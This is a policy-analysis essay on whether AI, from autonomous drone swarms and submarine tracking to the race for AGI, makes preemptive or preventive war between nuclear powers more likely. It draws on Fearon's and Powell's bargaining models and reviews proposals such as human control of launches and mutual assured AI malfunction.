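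A war that began this way would be an accident rather than a preemptive war, at least until governments took over. Nobody would have compared war with peace and chosen war, and the range of deals both sides would accept might be as wide as before. First-strike advantage matters earlier, because it is why both sides let their drones fire without permission. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events moved too fast for humans to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he said it might have to reconsider if it faced a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are".

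Altmann and Sauer's best evidence that removing human delay would be dangerous comes from the Cold War and the years after it, when both the United States and the Soviet Union received false warnings of nuclear attack. Sunlight reflected off clouds caused one, and a training tape loaded by mistake caused another. Each time, people double-checked and held back, which they had time to do because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. This history supports the claim that human delay has prevented disasters, but it is weaker evidence that militaries will give up that delay. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that commanders have a reason to keep people involved, because autonomous weapons might otherwise attack their own side faster than anyone could stop them.

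Fearon's inequality applies directly to Altmann and Sauer's other argument, which concerns deliberate attack. They give three reasons why a government with swarms might choose to strike: it would risk few of its own soldiers, the drones would be cheap, and a swarm arriving from many directions at once would be hard to stop. Saving soldiers and money reduces c_A and c_B, while a swarm that defenders cannot stop raises p_f and lowers p_s. Altmann and Sauer think that none of these factors would change much alone but that the combination would, and the arithmetic supports them. In the province example, a first-strike advantage of 0.1 still leaves room for a deal when c_A and c_B are each 0.1. If machines do the fighting and c_A and c_B fall to 0.04 each, the same advantage exceeds their sum of 0.08, and no deal can remove both sides' incentive to strike first.

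Fast conventional fighting could also affect how states manage nuclear weapons. Horowitz observes in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory. Leaders who fear losing before they have time to think may adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles instead of waiting for them to land. They may also authorise commanders in advance to launch. Horowitz thinks other fast weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, could have similar effects, but that AI adds the temptation to trust a machine's judgment over one's own.

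A leader who launches on a false warning believes the enemy has already attacked. He strikes first but intends to retaliate, so the cause of the war is misperception rather than preemption. Horowitz also suggests that AI could make such a mistake less likely, because software that recognised a launch sooner than people can would give leaders more time to decide.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

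A secure second-strike force depends on hiding at least some missiles, in submarines or on mobile launchers on land. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better sensors and more accurate weapons were making such forces easier to destroy.

Horowitz describes how AI might make mobile launchers and submarines easier to track. Drones could watch the launchers continuously, and software could combine their images with other intelligence to follow the launchers almost in real time. Sensors placed in advance at narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines as they went by. In a project called Task Force Ocean, the US Office of Naval Research has already tried to build software that tracks better than people do.

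Retaliation matters more here than who would win the war. Suppose a nuclear attack costs its victim five times the value of the disputed province, and the other costs of war come to 0.1 times that value for each side. As long as both sides can retaliate, going first can't improve the odds enough to make attacking worthwhile, because p_f − p_s can never exceed 1. An attacker gains by going first only if it can destroy the weapons that would otherwise hit it. In the table, a state that destroys those weapons is assumed to win the war, and the odds are assumed to be even otherwise. The costs are those each side expects in a war it starts.

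| Who could disarm the other by striking first? | Least that A will accept | Most that B will let A have | Divisions safe from attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | All |
| Only B | 0 | 0.1 | A gets a tenth or less |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.1 | None |

If only B can disarm A, the two can still reach a peaceful deal, but B can use threats to get most of what it wants. A has nothing to gain by attacking, and B will accept no less than nine tenths of the province. If each side can disarm the other, both demand at least nine tenths, so any deal would leave at least one side with a reason to attack. Wohlstetter saw this instability in exposed bombers, and it would return if both sides acquired AI-aided surveillance.

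The table leaves out uncertainty about what the other side is about to do. In a crisis, a state that thinks an enemy first strike would destroy its missiles may fire them first, even if it has no hope of disarming the enemy. It would have to be nearly sure that an attack was coming, since the enemy could still retaliate. Horowitz describes this pressure on states whose submarines and mobile launchers an enemy might track. This is preemption in the strict sense, and it comes from a fall in p_s, the threatened state's prospects if it lets the other side go first.

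The threat of a first strike can lead to preemption even if it isn't real, because the decision depends on what leaders believe. Fearon has argued that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker, and Horowitz himself points out that a mobile launcher can drive away after a drone spots it and before a missile arrives. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that unjustified worries about a first strike might still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

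Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest in a technology's early years, when militaries have started to use it but still overrate it. If both sides overestimate one side's sensors, that side might take risks, and its rival might prepare to fire early out of fear. Better information could calm both, but neither side can easily prove that its sensors are worse than they seem.

### Intruders in the command network

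Nuclear forces also depend on the networks that warn of an attack and carry the order to respond. Johnson and Krabill (2020), in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons*, expect AI-assisted cyberattacks to increase the risk of escalation, especially unintended escalation. They give the growing vulnerability of these networks as an example.

A state that wants only to read a rival's messages may have to enter the same systems it would enter to block the rival's orders on the first day of a war. If the rival finds the intruder during a crisis, it may be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to block its orders, and it doesn't know how many other intruders it has missed. If it waits, its orders may no longer reach its missiles.

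Schelling's model shows why it is dangerous for a state to discover an intrusion into its command network. The discovery raises both the state's estimate of the probability that an attack is coming and the amount it stands to lose if one does. Suppose the state puts the probability at 0.3. If a surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, the state should wait as long as the probability is below 0.5, so it waits. If the threat to its command network raises those stakes to 0.8 and −0.8, it should wait only if the probability is below 0.2, so it attacks. In Fearon's terms, the intrusion has lowered p_s. The state's attack is preemptive even if the intruder was only spying.

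An intrusion that the victim does not discover can instead lead to war by miscalculation, which lies outside Fearon's models of preemption. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win. The intruder can hardly correct the victim's mistake, because a victim that learned of the intrusion would close the gap in its defences. Japan had the same difficulty with Russia in 1904.

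A war could also cause alarm even if neither side meant to target the other's nuclear weapons. Horowitz notes that a purely conventional conflict could put nuclear forces at risk if they share command systems with conventional forces. Automated cyberattacks could spread into these shared systems before anyone had decided to attack them.

False information can mislead a government without any intrusion. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter with a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, and Israel's defence ministry then said the report was fictitious. Johnson uses the incident in Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* to introduce catalytic war, in which a third party provokes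 a war between two others. The incident shows how misperception can begin, but Pakistan's response fell far short of a decision to preempt.

The argument about cyber intrusion is based more on reasoning than on past cases. States have spied on each other's military networks for decades, and none is known to have responded with a preemptive attack. An intrusion would probably provoke one only during a severe crisis, when the victim already had other reasons to think war was close.

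### Striking before the deterrent is gone

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes that a rival in the race to build AGI is close to neutralising its deterrent. The warning appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

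The fear is partly preventive, though the phrase suggests preemption. The state Brundage describes fears that its rival will soon be able to attack, whether or not it thinks an attack is imminent. In the table above, this state is in the first row, where neither side can disarm the other, and it expects to move to the second, where it might have to accept a tenth of the province or less. The declining side would want to stop this power shift even if moving first brought no advantage in battle. The preemptive element is the fear that the rival, once safe from retaliation, would use its new ability to strike first.

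How such a state would act depends largely on how much time it has. If it expects to lose its deterrent within days, in the middle of a crisis, it can hardly separate the danger of an attack from the danger of decline. If it expects to lose it in two years, it can build more missiles, hide them better or put them on higher alert. A nuclear attack would be a strange choice in that case, because the rival could still retaliate in full. The state would be more likely to attack the AI programme that threatens its missiles, and that attack would be preventive.

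Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, treats the same fear as a motive for preventive action, and one that could operate even if a disarming strike were technically impossible. Brundage's warning is therefore a better reason to think that AI could undermine confidence in deterrence than to think that preemption would follow. (Writers on the subject do not always keep the terms apart. Horowitz defines strategic stability as the absence of pressure to launch a "preventive" strike and, two sentences later, a "preemptive" one.)

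### Who decides to launch

Governments have responded to fears about nuclear automation mainly by promising that people will stay in control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects statements by all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea. India has since repeated its position at the United Nations, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

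| State | Statement | What it promises or supports |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" in all cases, for informing the president's decisions as well as executing them |
| Britain and France | Joint paper with the United States, August 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
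| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Report to the review conference, 2026 | A decisive role for human involvement and judgment, with oversight by the top leadership |
| India | Speech at the United Nations, October 2026 | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations | Support for meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use |

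A promise of human control over only the decision to use nuclear weapons would allow AI to sift the warnings on which a leader bases that decision. The American, British and French wording also covers actions that inform the decision, so it should keep people involved in early warning too. But SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds no shared understanding of terms for such involvement, including "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control". Russia opposes using "meaningful human control" in international agreements for that reason. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the main nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice and enforce it.

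In November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* (2026), relaying a report in the South China Morning Post, claimed that the three countries were seeking a joint pledge on human control. No such pledge appeared, and the summit's declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. President Trump said afterwards that he and President Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

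More modest measures might do more to prevent false alarms. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) proposes that China, Russia and the United States notify one another before launching certain missiles. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, but China and the United States have none with each other.

Governments currently show little sign of wanting to hand launch decisions to machines. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, see "modest progress" towards agreement on human control. They also think AI in nuclear operations is a low priority for the Pentagon, which is more interested in using AI for planning and intelligence analysis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a launch, but that arms racing, miscalculation and machine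 speed are making people more likely to order one. Pledges of human control do little to reduce that risk because they don't limit drone swarms, submarine tracking or intrusions into a rival's command networks. A leader with full control of the launch decision could still preempt out of fear of any of these.

The states with the most to fear from a first strike also have the strongest reasons to automate. Horowitz thinks that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted to do so than states that are confident they could retaliate. The Soviet Union set a precedent with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. By most accounts, the system would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the general staff. Such a system weakens the motive to preempt by making it less useful to kill the enemy's leaders at the start of a war, but it also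 increases the danger of launching by mistake.

Automation might also make nuclear threats more believable, because a leader who has handed over the decision cannot back down at the last moment. Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz tested this on more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public, as Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports. Participants read a scenario in which Russia attacked Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. When an automated system controlled the strike, members of the public were over 13 percent more likely to believe that Russia would carry it out, and members of parliament were about 9 percent more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position, but even a moderate effect gives a state that relies on nuclear threats a reason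 to automate them or claim to have done so.

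## The view that the race for advanced AI makes prevention the main danger

A government that keeps people in charge of every launch decision could still have a reason for war unrelated to machine speed. Suppose its rival is close to building an AI system that would let it dominate every other state. The rival is not preparing an attack, and once it has the system it may never need to make one. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, calls preventive attack the path to conflict "most relevant to the AGI race". He means an attempt to halt or slow a rival's real or imagined progress towards more advanced AI. His deliberately loose definition covers sabotage, cyberattacks and the assassination of researchers as well as missile strikes, so some of these attacks would lead to war only if the victim retaliated.

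Mueller lists four powers that advocates of AGI expect it to give its owner: weapons and cyberattacks that other states cannot defend against, defences that could stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's political system. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thinks it would then take more than a few years to spread through major economies and armed forces. But he argues that the risk of war depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how quickly it arrives.

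A state that gained all four powers would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define the term more strictly as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is possible but think fear of it could be enough to tempt a rival into preventive war.

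Powell's condition for war shows how strong that temptation could be. War follows when the position of the rising side, A, improves by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. A state with a complete decisive advantage could take everything, so M_A, the amount A could secure by fighting, would rise to T, the whole value of the prize. If both sides are patient, everything else in the condition then cancels out except what the declining side, B, could secure by fighting today:

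M_B(now) > 0.

B attacks if it expects any net gain from a war today. In an ordinary power shift, the losses a war would cause give the two sides room for a deal. Here they prevent war only if B's losses would be at least as large as what it could expect to win.

### Why a promise would not help

A could try to remove B's fear by promising not to use its advantage. Patell and Guest, who write about the United States as the likely leader, explain why rivals would find such a promise hard to believe. A president might pledge never to use AI to threaten another country's survival, and breaking the pledge would damage America's reputation. But an aggressive government would make the same pledge, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it, accepting the damage because it had much more to gain. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign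 governments could do little to punish a state that dominated them.

Intentions can also change. Even if B believes A's present leaders are sincere, other people may be in office by the time A has the advantage, or the same people may want more once they can get it. Knowing that private companies are doing the work would not reassure B much either. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

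Patell and Guest think that reassurance could work. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that the United States would use one to destroy other states. The rival may also expect to catch up in time. The more doubts it already has, the less the United States has to do to keep it from attacking.

### What an attacker would have to believe

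The RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine these beliefs in more detail in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking what would have to be true for a state to go to war over AGI. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the four variables in their framework in *Import AI 430*.

The first is the expected shift in power. Its size is the gap between p_1 and p_2 in Fearon's model, the rising side's chances of winning a war before and after the shift. Its speed determines how much of the rise comes in a single period. Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. Fearon's model assumes a lasting lead, since the rising side's chance of winning stays at p_2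 forever. Clark points out that if AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

The second variable is how well an attack would work. In Fearon's model a war settles the dispute permanently, but a strike on data centres might only delay a rival, as the raid on Osirak did at best. Mueller names many possible targets: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models themselves, and the people who build or finance them.

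The third is the cost to the attacker, which in Fearon's model is c_B. For an attack on the United States or China, this is mainly the risk of retaliation. Mueller thinks that either country's nuclear weapons would do much to discourage a large attack, but that some attacks would be too small or too ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response. A state that expects to keep its role secret is especially hard to deter, though attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. Threatening to hit the attacker's own AI industry in return might not deter it, because a state that is losing the race could be glad to accept damage to its own industry in exchange for greater damage to its rival's.

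The last variable is whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable because, once stronger, it will attack or make excessive demands. Fearon's model assumes the worst, that the rising side always takes as much as it can get. In practice, leaders' fears depend heavily on who is rising. Britain, for example, is also behind the United States in AI, but nobody expects it to bomb American data centres.

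A simple calculation combines these variables. The outcome has a value of 1 for B if B survives under the present balance of power and 0 if B is destroyed, whether by A or in a general war. Let q be the probability that A will gain a decisive advantage and use it to destroy B, s the probability that an attack by B would end that threat, and e the probability that the attack would escalate to general war. B's expected value is then 1 − q if it waits and (1 − e)(1 − q + sq) if it attacks.

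| What B believes | q | s | e | Value of waiting | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is serious and an attack would probably work | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| The danger is doubtful | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| A's data centres are dispersed and well protected | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| An attack could easily lead to general war | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

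B attacks only in the first row, but the first two rows differ less than they seem to. If B sees an 80 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, the same chance that A would then get it, and the same chance that A would then use it to destroy B, q is about 0.5. If each chance is 50 percent, q is only 0.125, and B waits.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. One possible reason, based on the table, is that an attack makes sense only if several beliefs hold at once, so a change in any one of them can be enough to prevent it. Their remedy is aimed at s. If AGI depends on very large data centres, they recommend building them in scattered, hardened and redundant sites, so that no single strike could stop the programme.

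Exercises at RAND give a little evidence that officials' beliefs would matter in this way. In the series described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants had to recommend how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants did not have to live with the results, so the exercises are better evidence of which beliefs push people towards aggression than of how likely a real government is to act on them.

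### Why the leader may be the likelier attacker

Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios for preventive attack and also concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. They kept this conclusion in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

This is surprising because most fears about the AI race involve an attack by the state that is falling behind and sees that it is losing its last chance, much as German leaders did in 1914. A state that has just won the race to AGI would seem to have the least reason to start a war.

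But the winner may also be a declining side. If rivals can build AGI too, its lead will shrink. The winner is then B in Powell's condition, and the rival catching up is A. Winning may also have changed the other terms. Before anyone has used AGI, a state that is behind has to act on a forecast of what it can do. The leader has seen what it can do, and so has less reason to doubt what a rival could do with it. If AGI has improved the leader's intelligence, weapons and defences, its attack is more likely to succeed and it has less to fear from retaliation.

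Suppose the leader and the laggard fear each other equally, with q = 0.2. Waiting is then worth 0.80 to each of them. For the laggard, s is 0.6 and e is 0.2, as in the first row of the table, so attacking is worth 0.74 and it waits. For the leader, s is 0.8 and e is 0.05, so attacking is worth 0.91 and it attacks.

This reasoning applies only to a lead that is large but temporary. A state with a decisive advantage in Patell and Guest's sense could keep it indefinitely, so it would have no decline to prevent. The reasoning also assumes that AGI would make retaliation less dangerous, which Fearon disputes. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, when American leaders chose not to attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. That choice fits the finding that war is unlikely better than it fits the claim that prevention is the main danger, though one case is not enough to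 settle either.

If the ordering is right, the United States has to worry about its own temptation to strike first as well as China's. Clark concludes from the research that officials ought to understand how powerful AI may become, but that the leaders most convinced of its power are also the most likely to attack. Mueller advises a state in the lead not to oversell what AGI could do for its military power when its rival is already nervous. He admits that the US government has little control over this, because companies that want investment have strong reason to oversell AGI.

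### The beliefs behind the race

Some American writers argue that the United States should build advanced AI first to prevent a rival's monopoly. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this plan is dangerous if its own assumptions are true. They focus on artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing to build it assumes that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. If both are true, China and Russia would have to see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence, and might attack it before it was finished.

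They find only three ways to race without a serious risk of such an attack. Each keeps the rival from believing that p_2 will be much higher than p_1.

| What would keep the rival from attacking | What the rival expects | Problem for the state that wants to race |
|---|---|---|
| It does not understand what superintelligence could do | No important shift in power | Contradicts the assumption that governments understand |
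| It does not know about the project | No shift until it is too late to act | A project on the necessary scale would probably be impossible to hide |
| It thinks it can win the race itself | A shift in its own favour | The race must then be close, so victory is not assured |

Katzke and Futerman recognise that an all-out war with the United States would be as bad for the attacker as an American superintelligence. They think an adversary might still gamble on a limited attack, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope that Washington would not risk a nuclear exchange in reply. For this reason, they suggest that non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely. In the calculation above, the attacker would have to believe that e was low. Katzke and Futerman call these attacks "preemptive" because they would come before the superintelligence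 existed, but the motive would be preventive, because the attacker would be trying to stop a future shift in power.

This is a good reply to anyone who holds both assumptions, but it is a weaker guide to what China would do, because Chinese leaders may hold neither. Mueller suggests they might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies pioneer the technology, stealing what results they could, and expecting to put the technology to better use. An attack would then undermine their own strategy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Advocates of racing would reply that a decisive advantage leaves followers no time to catch up, but Beijing would have no reason to strike unless it agreed.

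Katzke and Futerman themselves are hopeful that states can avoid a race. If racing is so dangerous for everyone, each state should prefer mutual restraint to a race, and should race only if it expects the other to. They call this a trust dilemma, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better by racing whatever the other did. If the two could reliably check on each other, that would be enough to keep both from racing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that states could have a reason to cooperate when he adds shared dangers such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation to his game models of the race.

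### Sabotage as a deterrent

Another proposal would use the preventive motive to keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

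On this view, a state's bid to build advanced AI is enough to provoke its rivals, who would act before the system was finished or used in an attack. As Delaney summarises it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, rivals fear that their security and survival would be at risk if one state alone built an AI that exceeded human abilities in every strategically important domain. They might start with covert cyberattacks on the project and could end with physical strikes on its data centres and their power supplies.

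Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this arrangement could be stable because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. If every major power can cripple the others' projects, none can expect to gain from a bid for dominance, so none should make one. They argue that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, whether or not governments have adopted it as a policy. MAIM is one of three parts of their strategy. The other two are keeping weaponizable AI away from rogue actors and competing by using AI to strengthen one's own economy and armed forces.

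In Powell's terms, MAIM is meant to stop M_A from rising. This would avoid the commitment problem, because B would not have to trust A to use overwhelming power with restraint if A could never acquire it. The range of responses serves the same aim, since B can start with a cyberattack that carries little risk of escalation and move to something more violent only if the project continues.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, though, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM threatens an attack on a state that has not yet attacked anyone. If the threat fails to deter that state and its rival carries it out, the result is the preventive attack that the threat was supposed to make unnecessary. MAIM therefore depends on both sides having the same idea of what counts as a bid for dominance. Critics doubt that the threat is believable. The RAND commentary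 *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

MAIM also conflicts with Burdette and Demelash's advice to protect data centres. Protection reduces s and makes an attack less tempting, but it leaves B with no way to stop the power shift. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is believable only if s stays high, and Mueller cites Hendrycks and his co-authors for the idea of deliberately leaving American AI infrastructure vulnerable in order to reassure rivals. He adds that this would be hard to arrange, given how large and redundant the American AI industry is and how much of it is privately owned. Which policy is safer depends on what would happen if sabotage were impossible. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme on that question, as the writers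 who think preventive conflict most likely, and Burdette and his colleagues at the other.

### What American planners might prepare for

Policy researchers in Washington have started to take up the argument. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes's study for the Center for a New American Security, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect competition between the United States and China. It divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it while the other does not, and both have it. The state that is behind has most reason to attack in the second phase. In the third, the leading state is the monopolist Burdette and Demelash describe. Stokes warns that the phases might blur together if AGI emerges gradually or out of sight.

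According to press accounts, Stokes considers what Washington should do if a "surprise technological breakthrough" gave China AGI first or brought it close. He thinks the government should consider extreme actions, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. These could include preventive strikes before China has AGI. Officials would have to decide which facilities to attack and with which weapons, and weigh the dangers that might follow.

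What he formally recommends is more cautious. None of the study's nine recommendations is to attack China or to adopt a policy of doing so. The closest is to run an exercise on the circumstances in which Washington might act against a Chinese AGI programme, and the means it might use. Several of the others affect the same calculation:

| Recommendation | Effect on the preventive motive |
|---|---|
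| Track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems | Gives a better estimate of when, and how far, power will shift |
| Prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first | Makes a Chinese lead less likely to last, so there is less reason to strike |
| Keep US resources and technology from aiding China's AI development | Slows China's rise, but may make China feel that it is the declining side |
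| Create diplomatic channels with allies and China, with AGI on the agenda | Could reduce the belief that conflict is inevitable |

The study's general argument also weakens the case for a strike. Stokes thinks AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state that had it would first have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes prove unworkable. That delay would break a sudden rise in p into smaller steps, which in Fearon's model can make a deal possible. Stokes also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so. An exercise is a reasonable way to prepare for a surprise, but if China learned of it, Beijing might take it as evidence that an American attack was more likely.

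### Whether nuclear powers would take the risk

Rendall and colleagues assess the preventive motive in a more balanced way than MAIM or Burdette and Demelash do. They note that states have gone to preventive war before because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they see several reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Above all, both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity".

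Each of these doubts corresponds to a term in the calculation. Leaders who think of superintelligence as science fiction have a low q, a programme that would survive an attack means a low s, and nuclear weapons raise e by making escalation more harmful. But the first doubt could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's leading AIs were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems at an accelerating rate. Leaders who had ignored the danger for years might then suddenly have to revise their estimates of both the size and the speed of the shift, while s and e stayed the same.

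Rendall and colleagues compare such a moment to the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, when the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis supports their claim that a nuclear power might accept great danger to stop an adverse shift in power. It also supports Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the chance of war, because President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike and the two sides then made a deal. But the missiles were easy to photograph and remove, while a deal to stop an intelligence explosion would have to cover software that the other side could not see.

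The preventive motive might be more dangerous when combined with an existing dispute. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war. Mueller notes that in such a war, either power might attack the other's AI industry to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, showed that data centres can become targets in a war that is not about AI. A state that would never start a war to stop a rival's AI programme might still attack that programme once a war over Taiwan had begun, because it would already be suffering much of the harm it had wanted to avoid.

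## The view that neither motive is likely to start a great-power war

The fears described so far assume that AI could make a first strike against a great power look worthwhile. Sceptics doubt this because nuclear weapons already make such a strike disastrous for the attacker, and AI probably won't change that. They also point out that very few wars have been preemptive. Preventive motives are more common, but it is hard to find a war that they alone caused.

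### What AGI would have to undo

James Fearon, whose 1995 models define both commitment problems, makes the nuclear argument in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that reaching AGI first would not give a state the sudden leap in military power that could justify a panicked response, such as a preemptive attack. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's systems to superintelligence, so his argument does not depend on which of these arrives or when.

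A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which states usually could not do before 1945. Fearon follows Schelling in treating this as the real nuclear revolution. It is why North Korea can deter an American invasion without a great-power ally, though it has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. Thousands of extra American warheads do not change this, and Fearon thinks an economic boom driven by AGI would not either. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

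To undo nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, but he admits that nobody can rebut an argument that assumes a machine able to do anything physics allows. For example, he does not know how a country could defend itself against an AGI that could brainwash its leaders. He therefore asks what even a superintelligence could not do.

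The laws of physics limit an AGI only loosely, but randomness and complexity limit it too. If a general chooses between several plans of attack by flipping a coin in private, an AGI can't know the choice until the order goes out, because it lacks the detailed information needed to predict the coin. Missiles that change course unpredictably are hard to intercept for the same reason. Complexity is a broader obstacle. No machine could predict with certainty whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because the answer depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe.

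Fearon also points out that AGI would not remove the delay between having an idea and using it. Even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, a country would still have to manufacture the drones, train people to use them, and make thousands of small decisions among people who disagree. The delay matters mainly for preventive war, because a power shift that takes years gives the declining side time to respond, and it can often find a way to counter new weapons it sees coming.

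Nuclear powers have many ways to preserve their ability to retaliate. If AGI made it easier to break into command networks, they could disconnect those networks more thoroughly from the outside world. If it made missile defence nearly perfect, they could smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia's worries about American missile defences seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent to sensors, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could do the same in Lake Baikal.

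### Finding every weapon

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Fearon's main objection is that nobody could test such an operation. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day, but a disarming strike would happen once, against an enemy trying to make it fail. Simulations would help only if their assumptions were right, and the attacker could not check those assumptions.

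Suppose a state has 100 missiles, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 percent. If the chance for each missile is 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying them all rises to 90 percent. The attacker could not learn which per-missile figure is correct from any test short of war.

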